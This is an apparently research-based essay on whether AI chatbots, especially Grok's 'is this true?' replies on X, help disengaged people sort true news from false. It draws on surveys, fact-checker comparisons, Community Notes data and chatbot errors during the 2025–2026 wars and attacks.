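Across 45 markets, 33% of people who use chatbots for news, or about 3% of all respondents, have asked one to assess how reliable a news source is. Compared with other uses of chatbots, this one ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. This is probably the best survey evidence that chatbots appeal to people in the polluted environments Levy describes. But it comes from people who already asked chatbots about the news, so it leaves out those who have stopped asking anyone.

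Very few Americans turn to a chatbot first when news breaks. In December 2025, Pew asked 3,560 American adults where they typically turn first for more information about a breaking news event (Pew Research Center's *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*). Of those surveyed, 36% named their preferred news organization, 28% search engines, 19% social media and 1% chatbots. Even among adults under 30, only 2% named chatbots, although just 14% chose a news organization, compared with 59% of people aged 65 and over.

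People's habits in a crisis can change, however. When Pew asked a similar question in 2018, 54% named their preferred news organization and 15% a search engine. The two surveys offered slightly different options, so the comparison is rough, but a shift of that size in seven years suggests that the 1% could rise.

Another 5% said they don't look for more information at all. This may be the closest any of these surveys comes to counting people who have withdrawn, though some of the 5% may be content with what they have already heard.

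In 2025, 9% of people surveyed said they would use a chatbot to check a claim they thought might be false, according to Press Gazette. That is slightly more than the 7% who used chatbots for news each week that year, so a few people who don't get news from a chatbot would apparently still check something with one. Far more people named trusted news outlets, official sources or search engines. Young adults were more likely to choose chatbots, but even they put them well behind trusted news and official sources.

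More worryingly, 13% of respondents did not know what they would do to check information they thought might be wrong (Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*). The figure was 29% among the fifth of the sample who could not say where they stood politically, an answer the institute regards as often a sign of disengagement or alienation from politics. This group was much less likely than others to name news outlets, official sites or fact-checkers. The gap was smaller for people they know and trust, social media, and comments from other users. People with little formal education also knew fewer places to check.

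These are probably the people an AI assistant would most need to reach. They lean toward informal, conversational sources, which is mildly encouraging because chatbots are conversational. But they prefer to ask other people, and the institute does not list chatbots among the exceptions.

### Whether trust leads to use, or use to trust

Only 20% of people trust AI chatbots, but trust is much higher among chatbot users (44%) than non-users (17%). If about a tenth of people are users, then around 22% of those who trust chatbots use them for news each week, compared with around 7% of those who don't. People who trust chatbots would therefore be about three times as likely to use them, though more than half of users do not say they trust what they get.

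Trust and use are also correlated across countries, more strongly for chatbots than for social media. The Reuters Institute thinks this is because people come across news on social media while doing something else, whereas they ask a chatbot deliberately, which makes sense only if they expect a decent answer. If so, people who have concluded that nobody can be trusted would be less likely to try a chatbot, because they would first have to make an exception for it.

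The same figures could have other explanations. People might start by using a chatbot for recipes and emails, find its answers good, and come to trust it about the news. Or using a chatbot might not change anyone's trust, and the remaining users might be mostly satisfied because people who got poor answers quit. In the first case, getting withdrawn people to try a chatbot would be enough to win some of them over. In the second, it would mostly separate those who like it from those who quit.

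The German data do not settle this. People with a positive attitude to AI used it more for politics. The number of months people had used AI made no clear difference, but familiarity could still matter. The regression compares people with the same attitude to AI, so if long experience works by improving attitudes, this method would hide its effect. Researchers could test this more cleanly by following the same people over time, or by giving some of them a chatbot at random and comparing them with the rest.

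Mistakes do not seem to put users off much. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots come across information they think is inaccurate at least sometimes. In 2025 about a third of American chatbot news users told Pew that they found it difficult to tell what was true (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026)). Use has grown anyway. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews by Northwestern University researchers with twenty people who used AI to find news. All of them preferred it to going directly to a publisher, although they knew the answers were imperfect. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said that for many of them the convenience made up for this.

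If convenience can draw people to chatbots they don't much trust, it might also draw the exhausted people Satta describes. But someone who asks a chatbot because it is easy, and half-believes the answer, may be no closer to knowing what is true.

Trust may also matter less once someone sees an answer. Cameron Martel of Johns Hopkins University describes an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), a news feature in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. Half saw warning labels on false headlines and half did not. The labels cut belief in the headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, they still cut sharing by more than 16%. So a verdict can influence people who distrust its source, provided they see it. The labels had the advantage of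 appearing without anyone asking.

Nobody knows whether the same is true of AI verdicts. Glauser writes that there is far less information about public views of AI fact-checking than of human fact-checking. The surveys here mostly measure whether people trust news from chatbots in general, not whether they would accept a chatbot's word that a particular photograph is fake.

### What users do with the answers

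*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews that the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organization, held in October 2025 with 27 people in the United States and 26 in India. Participants shared their screens and showed how they used chatbots. All of them used one at least weekly and followed current events at least somewhat closely, so by design the study left out anyone who had withdrawn from the news. It is still the best account of how chatbots fit into people's news habits, and it suggests what a withdrawn person would need to use one well.

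None of the interviewees relied on chatbots alone for news. They used them to get updates on stories they already knew, to find background that articles leave out, and to check stories they did not believe. Some tagged the chatbot in the comments under a post to ask whether it was real. Several moved back and forth between the chatbot and news sites. One Indian interviewee, who avoided television news because of its bias, would read ten to twelve articles on a subject such as Gaza, open the links ChatGPT gave, and compare the articles with its summary. This is close to what renewed engagement would look like, though the interviewee was evidently already a careful reader who had found another tool.

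Most of the others checked much less. They treated the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate, and rarely opened them. One American explained that there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Hagar's interviewees in the Northwestern study similarly looked for names such as CNN among the citations and transferred their trust in CNN to the answer, which one of them called "a transitive property". Delegating judgment this way can fail because the chatbot may misreport CNN even if CNN is reliable.

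When the CNTI interviewees did check a chatbot's answer, it was usually because the stakes were high, as with legal rights or visa applications, or because the answer contradicted what they already thought. People who check only when they disagree with an answer will miss errors that match their assumptions. The interviewees most often checked by asking a second chatbot the same question, which helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

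Well over half of the interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, but none stopped using chatbots because of it. They were more patient with chatbots than with news outlets, correcting them and asking again. Many thought poorly of the news media in general but fairly well of chatbots. Almost none of the interviewees could explain how journalists or chatbots work. Some in India used chatbots to escape the bias of the mainstream media, apparently without realizing that chatbots learn largely from those media.

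Some users caught chatbots giving them outdated information. One person asking about college football received last year's schedule. Another, following fast-moving news about a war, noticed that the linked articles were a month old. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that these people spotted the problem because they were already well informed. Someone who had stopped following the news would probably have taken the old schedule or articles as current.

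People who use chatbots for news are about as likely to say they often click through to the original source as people who use search engines for news. Across 27 markets, 42% of chatbot news users say they do, compared with 44% for search engines and 36% for social media. Among all respondents, only 4% say they always or often click through from a chatbot's answer, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media, but that 4% is low because only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news.

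Chatbot users and search users report opening sources about equally often. That is hard to believe, because few people opened the links when researchers watched them in interviews, and the institute warns that respondents may give the answer that sounds better. The interviews and the survey covered different people, so the comparison is not exact, but the real rate is probably well below the reported 42%.

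People's reasons for clicking through are more encouraging. Chatbot users who click through are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the news or find out more about the source. They are less likely to say they want more detail (about 51%, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users). A minority of chatbot users therefore treat the answer as a claim to check, which renewed engagement requires.

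### What the surveys cannot see

Most of these questions are about chatbots that people open on purpose, but many people now see AI answers without choosing to. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. The 28% of Americans who turn first to a search engine for breaking news may therefore be reading an AI's account of it, even though they wouldn't count themselves among the 1% who turn to a chatbot. Google holds back its summaries for some searches about breaking news, so they are least likely to appear in the first hours of an attack, but they do appear for broader questions about a war.

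People with little trust in AI would still see a summary at the top of a page they were going to look at anyway. AI may therefore already reach many people who have given up on sorting truth from fabrication, in the same incidental way that social media reaches people who don't look for news. It is doubtful that this counts as uptake, because reading a summary that happens to be there is more like Ogba hearing about the news from her mother than like trying to find something out.

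Asking people whether they use chatbots for news also misses some relevant use. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, Norway and the United States. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that 38% of people in that survey had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier. That is almost four times the 10% who use chatbots for news, although the two figures come from surveys of different sets of countries. Someone who asks whether it is safe to fly to Dubai this week, or whether a vaccine is dangerous, is trying to find out what is true but may not think of it as news. Only 12% of people in the nine-country survey were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, so people seem to distinguish between asking a chatbot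 and reading journalism that a machine wrote.

A more basic problem is that surveys like these would miss the people an assistant had brought back. Suppose a man stopped following the news in 2023, in 2025 began asking a chatbot about the war, and got interested enough to read a newspaper again. In a 2026 survey he would appear as an engaged reader who also uses a chatbot, and would add to the evidence that chatbots attract people who already follow the news. The published figures don't rule out cases like his. Interest in news has fallen in most countries over the same years, which limits how many there could be, but a survey that questions different people each year cannot count them.

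Surveys also ask about ordinary weeks, but people are most likely to give up on judging whether reports are true during a war or an election. Martel told Glauser that there was "at least anecdotal evidence" of people using AI models to follow unfolding events, a practice he found troubling. Better evidence would have to come from records of what people asked at such times, but most chatbot conversations are private.

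## What happened when X users asked Grok whether posts were true

Since March 2025, X users have been able to question Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, underneath another person's post. Unlike most chatbot conversations, these exchanges are public and stay on the site, so researchers can count the claims people doubted and the answers Grok gave. The records show people trying to sort true from false when they came across a claim, but not what they believed afterwards.

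### How asking Grok works

X users who doubt a post reply to it with the handle @grok and a question, most often some version of "is this true?". Grok's account posts an answer underneath, where anyone who opens the thread can read it. The median wait was under three minutes in spring 2025, according to *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), and 59 seconds by early 2026, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

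The AI search company Perplexity runs a bot on X similar to Grok. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counts 1,555,275 English-language requests for a fact-check to the two bots between February and September 2025. The study has been revised several times, and this figure is from the September 2026 version, as reported by Wack and Warren. The February version gave 1,671,841. "Is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

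X also has a slower system run by people, called Community Notes. Volunteers write a short note on a post and classify the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other volunteers rate the note, and X says it shows the note to everyone who sees the post if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. A Grok answer can arrive within a minute because it doesn't need anyone's agreement, but that also means nobody has checked it.

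### What people asked, and who saw the answers

Bobek and colleagues sampled 169,137 exchanges from the feature's first three months and had an AI model sort the requests by purpose. Users most often wanted information, such as who was in a picture (36.6% of requests). They asked Grok to verify something in 17.8% of requests, wanted help with an argument or an opinion on one in 12.5%, and were joking in 9.9%. Four in five requests were replies to something already in a thread, so people mostly used Grok to make sense of posts they had come across.

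Few others saw the answers. X displayed the median reply 44 times, and it got no likes, reposts or replies. Someone who only scrolls will rarely come across a verdict from Grok. In Martel's experiment, by contrast, people saw warning labels on headlines without asking for them. To benefit from Grok, most withdrawn people will have to ask it something themselves, in public.

Bobek and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow, because 76.8% of the users in their sample asked only once. The sample probably can't show that adoption is shallow. In the February version of the study by Renault and colleagues, fact-checks made up 7.6% of all exchanges with the two bots, which implies about 22 million exchanges in English. Bobek and colleagues covered a shorter period, but their sample still probably included only a few percent of exchanges. If it included one in fifty, about nine in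 ten of the sampled users who had asked Grok ten times would appear only once. Many of the apparent one-time users could therefore be regulars.

Only 4.9% of the 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about received any Community Note. The share was higher for posts that someone asked Grok to verify, but still only about 10% of those received a note, and 2.2% received one that volunteers rated helpful enough to show. Posts that drew more questions to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful note, once the researchers accounted for the posts' popularity and other features. So volunteers do not seem to have chosen which posts to write notes on based on where people were asking Grok questions.

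People also typically asked Grok to verify a post long before a helpful note would have arrived. The median request came six hours after the post, and the median helpful note came after 21 hours. So for most posts that users doubted, Grok's answer was the only verdict X offered, and for most of the others it was the first.

### How often Grok agreed with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts that both bots had answered, using the categories false, uncertain and true. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. With only 188 posts, the 1.4-point gap could easily be chance. In the paper's February version, which used 100 posts, the figures were 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers. That looked like a clear shortfall for Grok, and Bobek and colleagues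 quote this older result.

Grok matched the fact-checkers 58% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time, which suggests that these posts were hard to rate. Suppose each fact-checker picks the right category with probability p and, when wrong, is equally likely to pick either of the other two. Two of them then agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both make the same mistake, which has probability (1 − p)²/2. Setting the sum equal to 0.593 gives an accuracy of about 75% for each fact-checker, and the same reasoning gives about 73% for Grok. These estimates are rough because they assume that people make their mistakes independently. Fact-checkers trained in similar ways probably share some mistakes, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

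These ratings apply to Grok 3, which X has since replaced. Rand reported in February that Grok 4 agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time, as often as the fact-checkers then agreed with one another. The researchers had queried Grok 4 directly instead of through the bot on X. Newer models probably do better.

Grok's average accuracy on ordinary posts is a poor guide to its accuracy in a crisis. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers during that war. In *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026), Indicator journalist Alexios Mantzarlis accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against trusting it on fast-moving news.

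### Whether the answers changed beliefs

Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 American adults to test whether such verdicts change people's minds. Reading an AI fact-check moved people's beliefs toward its verdict by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. This is good evidence that AI fact-checks improve beliefs when the verdict is right and people read it. Like other experiments on recruited volunteers, this one can't measure how many people would choose to use the fact-checks.

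Democrats and Republicans also responded differently when they learned that a fact-check came from Grok, presumably because Republicans trust Grok more. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Musk is a partisan figure in the United States, and xAI can change Grok's instructions at any time, so Democrats have an understandable reason to be wary.

The people who ask for fact-checks show the same split. According to Rand, Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to ask Perplexity. The choice of bot matters because the two can disagree. In the February version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and opposite ratings, one true and one false, to 13.6%.

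But Republicans often questioned their own side's posts, since users of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans than by Democrats. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. Republicans may have asked about their own side only because of whose posts X shows them, but someone who just wanted to discredit the other party would have little reason to question their own.

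Other experiments have had different results on which party AI fact-checks reach. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two online experiments from 2020 and 2022, before Grok existed. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives, while conservatives reacted about the same to both. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, found that AI can work better than traditional methods on Republicans. Both may be right, because Hegemann studied engagement with misinformation and the Colorado report covers belief in it. Neither result suggests that one party always resists AI, so the split over Grok probably has more to do with Grok itself than with AI in general.

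If only one party trusts a fact-checker, someone who has withdrawn because every source seems to belong to a side is likely to see it as one more partisan outlet.

### Half of the doubted posts were true

Wack and Warren asked how much of what people doubt is false. They took a random tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and included a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", a sample of 47,899 queries. They excluded queries about posts that had disappeared by August or were themselves replies, since volunteers rarely write notes on replies. That left 29,294 posts. Claude, an AI model, sorted Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined.

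Of the posts it answered, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and it declined to judge the rest. Among the 19,042 posts it called either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. That share ranged from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and the environment, and was 50.8% for war and geopolitics.

Grok supplied all the verdicts, so if it tended to agree with whatever it read, true posts would seem more common than they are. To check this, Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge a sample of 600 queries without seeing Grok's answers. Where Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Correcting Grok's verdicts with Perplexity's, and counting each query separately, gives an estimated true share of 50.2%. The two models learned from much the same web and may share mistakes, so this check supports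 the estimate but doesn't settle it.

Deleted posts could also have skewed the results, since people probably delete false posts more often than true ones. About 11.5% of the posts had disappeared by August 2026, but even if all of them had been false, the share of true posts would have fallen only to about 45%.

Almost 90% of the answered queries were about whether a claim was true, and only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. The 5% figure is probably too low, because the search phrases did not include "is this real" or "is this AI", which people would naturally ask about a suspicious video.

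### Why Community Notes cannot confirm a true post

X showed a Community Note on only 3.3% of the questioned posts. The share was 7.0% for posts Grok judged false and 1.6% for posts it judged true. Separate evidence suggests that notes miss most falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looked at false claims on X about the November 2026 US midterm elections and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

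X never displays a note confirming that a post is true. Volunteers can write and rate such notes, but the scoring code filters them out before any can earn "Helpful" status, which a note needs for display. X temporarily stopped giving these notes a rating status in March 2022, after observing that raters often said the post didn't need a note. It later resumed, but still doesn't allow "Helpful". X says in its documentation that it plans to change this.

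Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's sample, more than a quarter of all the notes on those posts, but X displayed none of them. Raters marked these notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post as misleading. X's scoring also requires agreement across different points of view, so some of the confirming notes would have failed anyway.

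A displayed note may even make a true post look false to readers who notice only that the post has one. X displayed notes on 152 posts that Grok had judged true. In more than half of these notes, the volunteers disagreed with Grok about the central claim. In 37.4%, they objected to something else, such as the framing or an outdated detail. One volunteer conceded that "the core story is true" and then corrected two smaller facts.

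Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. Across 39 organizations, only 8% of verdicts were "true", and that share has fallen over time. Wack and Warren point to one exception, Wisconsin Watch, which gave a verdict of true in 73.7% of its checks. Its journalists answer readers' questions with a yes or a no, whereas most fact-checkers choose claims themselves and tend to choose false ones. Grok's users also decide what it checks.

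### What it costs to reject everything

People need confirmation of true things more than discussions of misinformation usually suggest. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, by Pfänder and Altay, which found that people are worse at recognizing true news than false news. They also cite experiments by Hoes and colleagues, in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and coverage of misinformation lowered belief in falsehoods but made true information seem less credible too. The Canadian video about disinformation had a similar effect.

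Blanket doubt is easy to mistake for caution, because someone who rejects everything never falls for a fake. But they also reject everything true, and may never find out about those errors. If people doubted 100 posts, of which 51 were true and 49 false, someone who rejected them all would make 51 errors and believe no falsehoods. Someone who followed a judge that was right 80% of the time on true and false posts alike, which is roughly how often Perplexity agreed with Grok, would make about 20 errors, rejecting about 10 true posts and believing about 10 false ones.

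| What the person does with 100 doubted posts | True posts rejected | False posts believed | Total errors | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of them | 51 | 0 | 51 | 0 points |
| Believes all of them | 0 | 49 | 49 | 0 points |
| Follows a judge who is right 80% of the time | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 points |
| Follows a judge who is right 73% of the time | 14 | 13 | 27 | 46 points |

People who believe every post and people who believe none both score zero for discernment (the share of true posts believed minus the share of false posts believed), because neither group is telling one post from another.

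Being fooled can be worse than rejecting a truth, so total errors may not be the right measure. Suppose believing a falsehood is w times as bad as rejecting a truth. The weighted error total is then 51 for the person who rejects everything and 10.2 + 9.8w for the person who follows the 80% judge. The two are equal when w is about 4.2, so rejecting everything is better only for someone who thinks being fooled is more than about four times as bad. With a judge who is right 73% of the time, the rough estimate for Grok 3, the threshold falls to about 2.8. Someone deciding whether to send money to a stranger's disaster appeal might well be above either threshold, while someone deciding whether to believe an evacuation order should be far below both.

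The example also assumes that she accepts every verdict and that the judge is no worse on true posts than on false ones. Grok sometimes calls true posts false, which feeds blanket doubt. In October 2025 it told users that an aerial shot on the American channel MSNBC was from 2017. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025) explains that the footage was genuine and current. Grok had cited a proposed Community Note that had passed no check. Senator Ted Cruz was among those who accused MSNBC of lying, in a post he later deleted.

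Still, the comparison favors asking Grok. It confirmed about half of what people doubted, and an experiment by Wack and others found that confirming accurate content can strengthen belief in it. People may also welcome confirmation. In a four-country survey experiment that Wack and Warren cite, respondents were more willing to engage with a correction framed as confirming a truth than as refuting a falsehood.

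### Whether asking is effort or a way to avoid it

Someone who sincerely asks Grok whether a post is true has noticed a claim, doubted it and acted on the doubt. That would be a real change for a person who had given up on all three. But some people who type "is this true?" are mocking the poster or pretending to take obvious satire seriously. Claude classed 24.4% of all the queries that Wack and Warren collected, and about 14% of those in the main sample, as rhetorical or as containing no question. The true share is uncertain because the wording is nearly always the same, so the coder has to guess the intention from the post. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous. Removing the queries that Claude classed as insincere raised the share of true posts in Wack and Warren's main result only slightly, from 51.4% to 53.2%.

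Mockery matters more for engagement than for that percentage. Someone who is mocking has already reached a verdict and wants an audience for it. The people who use Grok most seem somewhat more interested in arguing than in checking. Among the users Bobek and colleagues sampled more than once, 18.6% of requests were part of a debate and 15% were for verification, compared with 10.3% and 20.2% among users who appeared once.

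Even when someone asks Grok a sincere question, the answer can be used to accuse others. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes an X user who told someone "You're sharing fake photos" based on a Grok answer. Grok had said only that a reverse image search could not find the exact source, which the user treated as proof that the photos were fake.

Grok's answers also give people little to follow up. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of answers named or linked a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. That is a problem for re-engaging people, because about seven answers in ten offered no particular source to open. Askers could still request a source or search for one, but those willing to do that probably didn't need much drawing back. An answer that named two outlets and showed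 where they differed would take no longer to read and would give the asker something to check.

Neither study followed the askers afterwards. Wack and Warren didn't observe whether people accepted Grok's answers, and Bobek and colleagues didn't measure whether people trusted them. The best available clue to whether people ask Grok instead of checking claims themselves comes from Community Notes, where checking takes work. Indicator describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou projected the trend in Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch. Over the next three months, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw fewer notes and suggest that the bots may replace Community Notes more than complement it, but don't claim to have shown that Grok caused the fall.

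Three months is a short baseline, and the later numbers are mixed. In the public data that Wack and Warren used, volunteers and other contributors wrote about 1,046,000 notes in 2024 and 810,000 in 2025, a 23% drop. In the first nine months of 2026 they wrote about 877,000, already more than in all of 2025. But X began admitting AI note-writers in September 2025, and Indicator found that by January 2026 they accounted for about 18% of the notes rated helpful. The total could therefore recover even as people kept leaving.

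If Grok does take volunteers away from Community Notes, the loss will mostly affect people who never ask Grok anything. They see notes under posts without having to ask, but almost nobody sees an answer from Grok except the person who asked for it.

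## Chatbots as judges of truth in wars and attacks, 2025 and 2026

Wack and Warren's sample of questions to Grok ends on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In the two months before that, Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts it replied about. Giving verdicts this readily does little harm when somebody has already established the facts and put them online, but often nobody has done so in the first hours of a war or an attack.

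### Why the first hours are hardest

A chatbot's training can't include a strike that happened this morning, so it has to rely on web search. Stockwell (2026), a security researcher at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) in Britain's Alan Turing Institute, writes in *Riot Starter* that chatbots use poor-quality pages and viral posts when reliable information is scarce. They usually still answer, in the same authoritative tone as ever.

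*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had just published in six languages. Four of the six got more than 90% right. Turning off web search cut accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. More than 70% of the mistakes happened because a chatbot found the wrong page or no relevant page. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always answered correctly.

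That result is impressive, but a BBC article contained the answer to every question in the test. Early in a crisis, such an article may not exist yet. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*, Broderick McDonald, an Oxford researcher who also works with the Turing Institute, says journalists may need hours or even days to verify something, while fabrications begin shaping the story almost at once. He calls this gap an "information void".

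After the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect, and riots followed. A parliamentary inquiry found that the lack of facts about the suspect "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". According to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*, Channel3Now's owners had set it up through a service that promotes AI-written content as a source of passive income. A chatbot that searched for the killer's name on the evening of the murders could have found the false name and no official one to check it against.

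*AI Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), a policy memo, notes that the public depends most on accurate information during a crisis, when it is also most susceptible to false information. Someone who had given up on the news might well start asking questions if missiles were landing nearby.

### The Israel–Iran war of June 2025

The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 was one of the first in which people could ask a chatbot about footage in the replies beneath it. DFRLab, which investigates online disinformation, collected the roughly 450,000 posts that Grok published from 12 to 15 June. An AI classifier linked nearly 130,000 of them to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with verification and misinformation.

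An AI-generated video that appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins was seen more than 6.8 million times. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to check with Grok. Grok contradicted him, but users kept asking, and it replied 312 times in all. Sometimes it confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. It placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and said the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, though its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

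Before X displayed a Community Note on the video, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The share was 34% including replies that accepted the damage but put it at another airport. If each reply had a 34% chance of calling the damage real, there was about a 45% chance (2 × 0.34 × 0.66) that only one of two people asking separately would get a confirmation. Anyone reading the thread could see both kinds of answer. Seeing both is probably worse than seeing no answer for a person who already suspects that nobody knows anything.

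Grok's replies improved after volunteers checked the video. The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times in saying that the video was not authentic, although some replies still called the footage real.

Accurate news did not always help chatbots identify fakes. Another AI video showed buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. In several replies, Grok called it real, relying on live reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were accurate, but they covered the attacks in general and could not show whether the clip was genuine. A real attack makes a fake video of it more believable, and a chatbot can easily find news that seems to support the video.

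Grok did better with a rumor that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The person who posted it had posted the same thing earlier as an April Fool's joke. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. It may have helped that the claim was text, with no footage to misread.

Other chatbots had trouble with pictures too. NPR (2025) showed several of them images said to come from the war. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini correctly answered that one image was from somewhere else but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Anthropic's Claude replied it could not authenticate what NPR had sent.

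In *Meta Oversight Board*, a comment submitted to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Stockwell (2025) wrote that the X accounts of both Grok and Perplexity seemed to support a claim that China was giving Iran active military help. Stockwell worried most about the effect on civilians. When Grok called AI videos of missile strikes on Israeli cities genuine, it added to the uncertainty of people trying to find out where they would be safe.

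### Attacks and protests later in 2025

After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok wrongly told users that a registered Democrat from Utah had been identified as the killer, and attributed the claim to major news outlets. Chatbot users in the Northwestern study tended to trust answers that cited outlets they trusted, a habit that in this case would have led them to accuse an innocent person.

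In the next two errors, Grok misidentified a real video and accepted a fake image. London's Metropolitan Police shared a video of the crowd at a "Unite the Kingdom" rally, and Grok falsely claimed that it showed an anti-lockdown protest in 2020, according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact. The claim drew two million views, The Independent reports. In December, after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney, Grok called a fabricated image of the attack authentic.

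Both cases appear in the CETaS report *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, which Stockwell, McDonald and Ardi Janjeva published in February 2026. They reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025, starting with Southport, in which AI-enabled information threats played a part.

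The count of 15 crises covers any harmful use of AI, including deepfakes, networks of fake accounts and attempts to corrupt the data that models learn from, so it is not a count of chatbot failures. It is good evidence that fabrication now accompanies most kinds of public emergency. But it doesn't show how often chatbots gave people correct answers during these crises, because researchers collecting harmful incidents have little reason to record correct answers.

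### The Middle East war of 2026

The war that lasted from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire took effect on 8 April produced far more fabricated material. AI tools had accounted for only about 4–5% of disinformation in the European elections, Stockwell told the Newseria news agency, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* quotes Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, who thought within five days of the war's start that it might already have set a record for the number of AI-generated videos and images, and notes that people were also wrongly flagging real images as fake.

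The fact-checker Factnameh, run by ASL19, is the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network, and it published 92 fact-checks and investigations during the war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counts 3 replies in which Grok named Factnameh on 27 February, 147 on 28 February and 214 on 1 March. By the ceasefire the total was 560, in 17 languages.

Factnameh did this count itself and has an interest in showing that chatbots rely on it. The count covers only replies that named Factnameh, and it doesn't show how many of those replies were correct or what Grok told everyone else who asked about the same footage.

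The first two days of the war account for 361 of the 560 mentions, and the other 38 days average about five a day at most. People may have asked fewer questions about footage from Iran after the first two days, or Grok may have switched to the larger news organizations that later cited Factnameh's findings. In either case, the demand came at the start, when few others had checked anything.

The numbers are also very small compared with the likely number of questions. In June 2025 Grok published about 16,000 verification posts a day about the conflict (half of 130,000, over four days). If Grok posted at a similar pace in 2026, replies naming Factnameh made up only around 1% of the total in the first two days. The true share could be quite different, because the two wars differed in scale and DFRLab concentrated on three languages.

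### The school in Minab

On the war's first day, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 160 children and five staff members, according to ASL19. Some posts claimed that the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Others blamed a misfired Iranian missile, often citing unrelated material as evidence. Factnameh began checking within hours and traced key footage to the school. Grok repeatedly cited these findings.

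But Grok also gave people the opposite answer. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026), written during the war, describes replies that attributed videos of the strike to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. Asked about pictures of graves freshly dug in Minab for the victims, Grok placed them in Jakarta in some replies and gave a different explanation in others.

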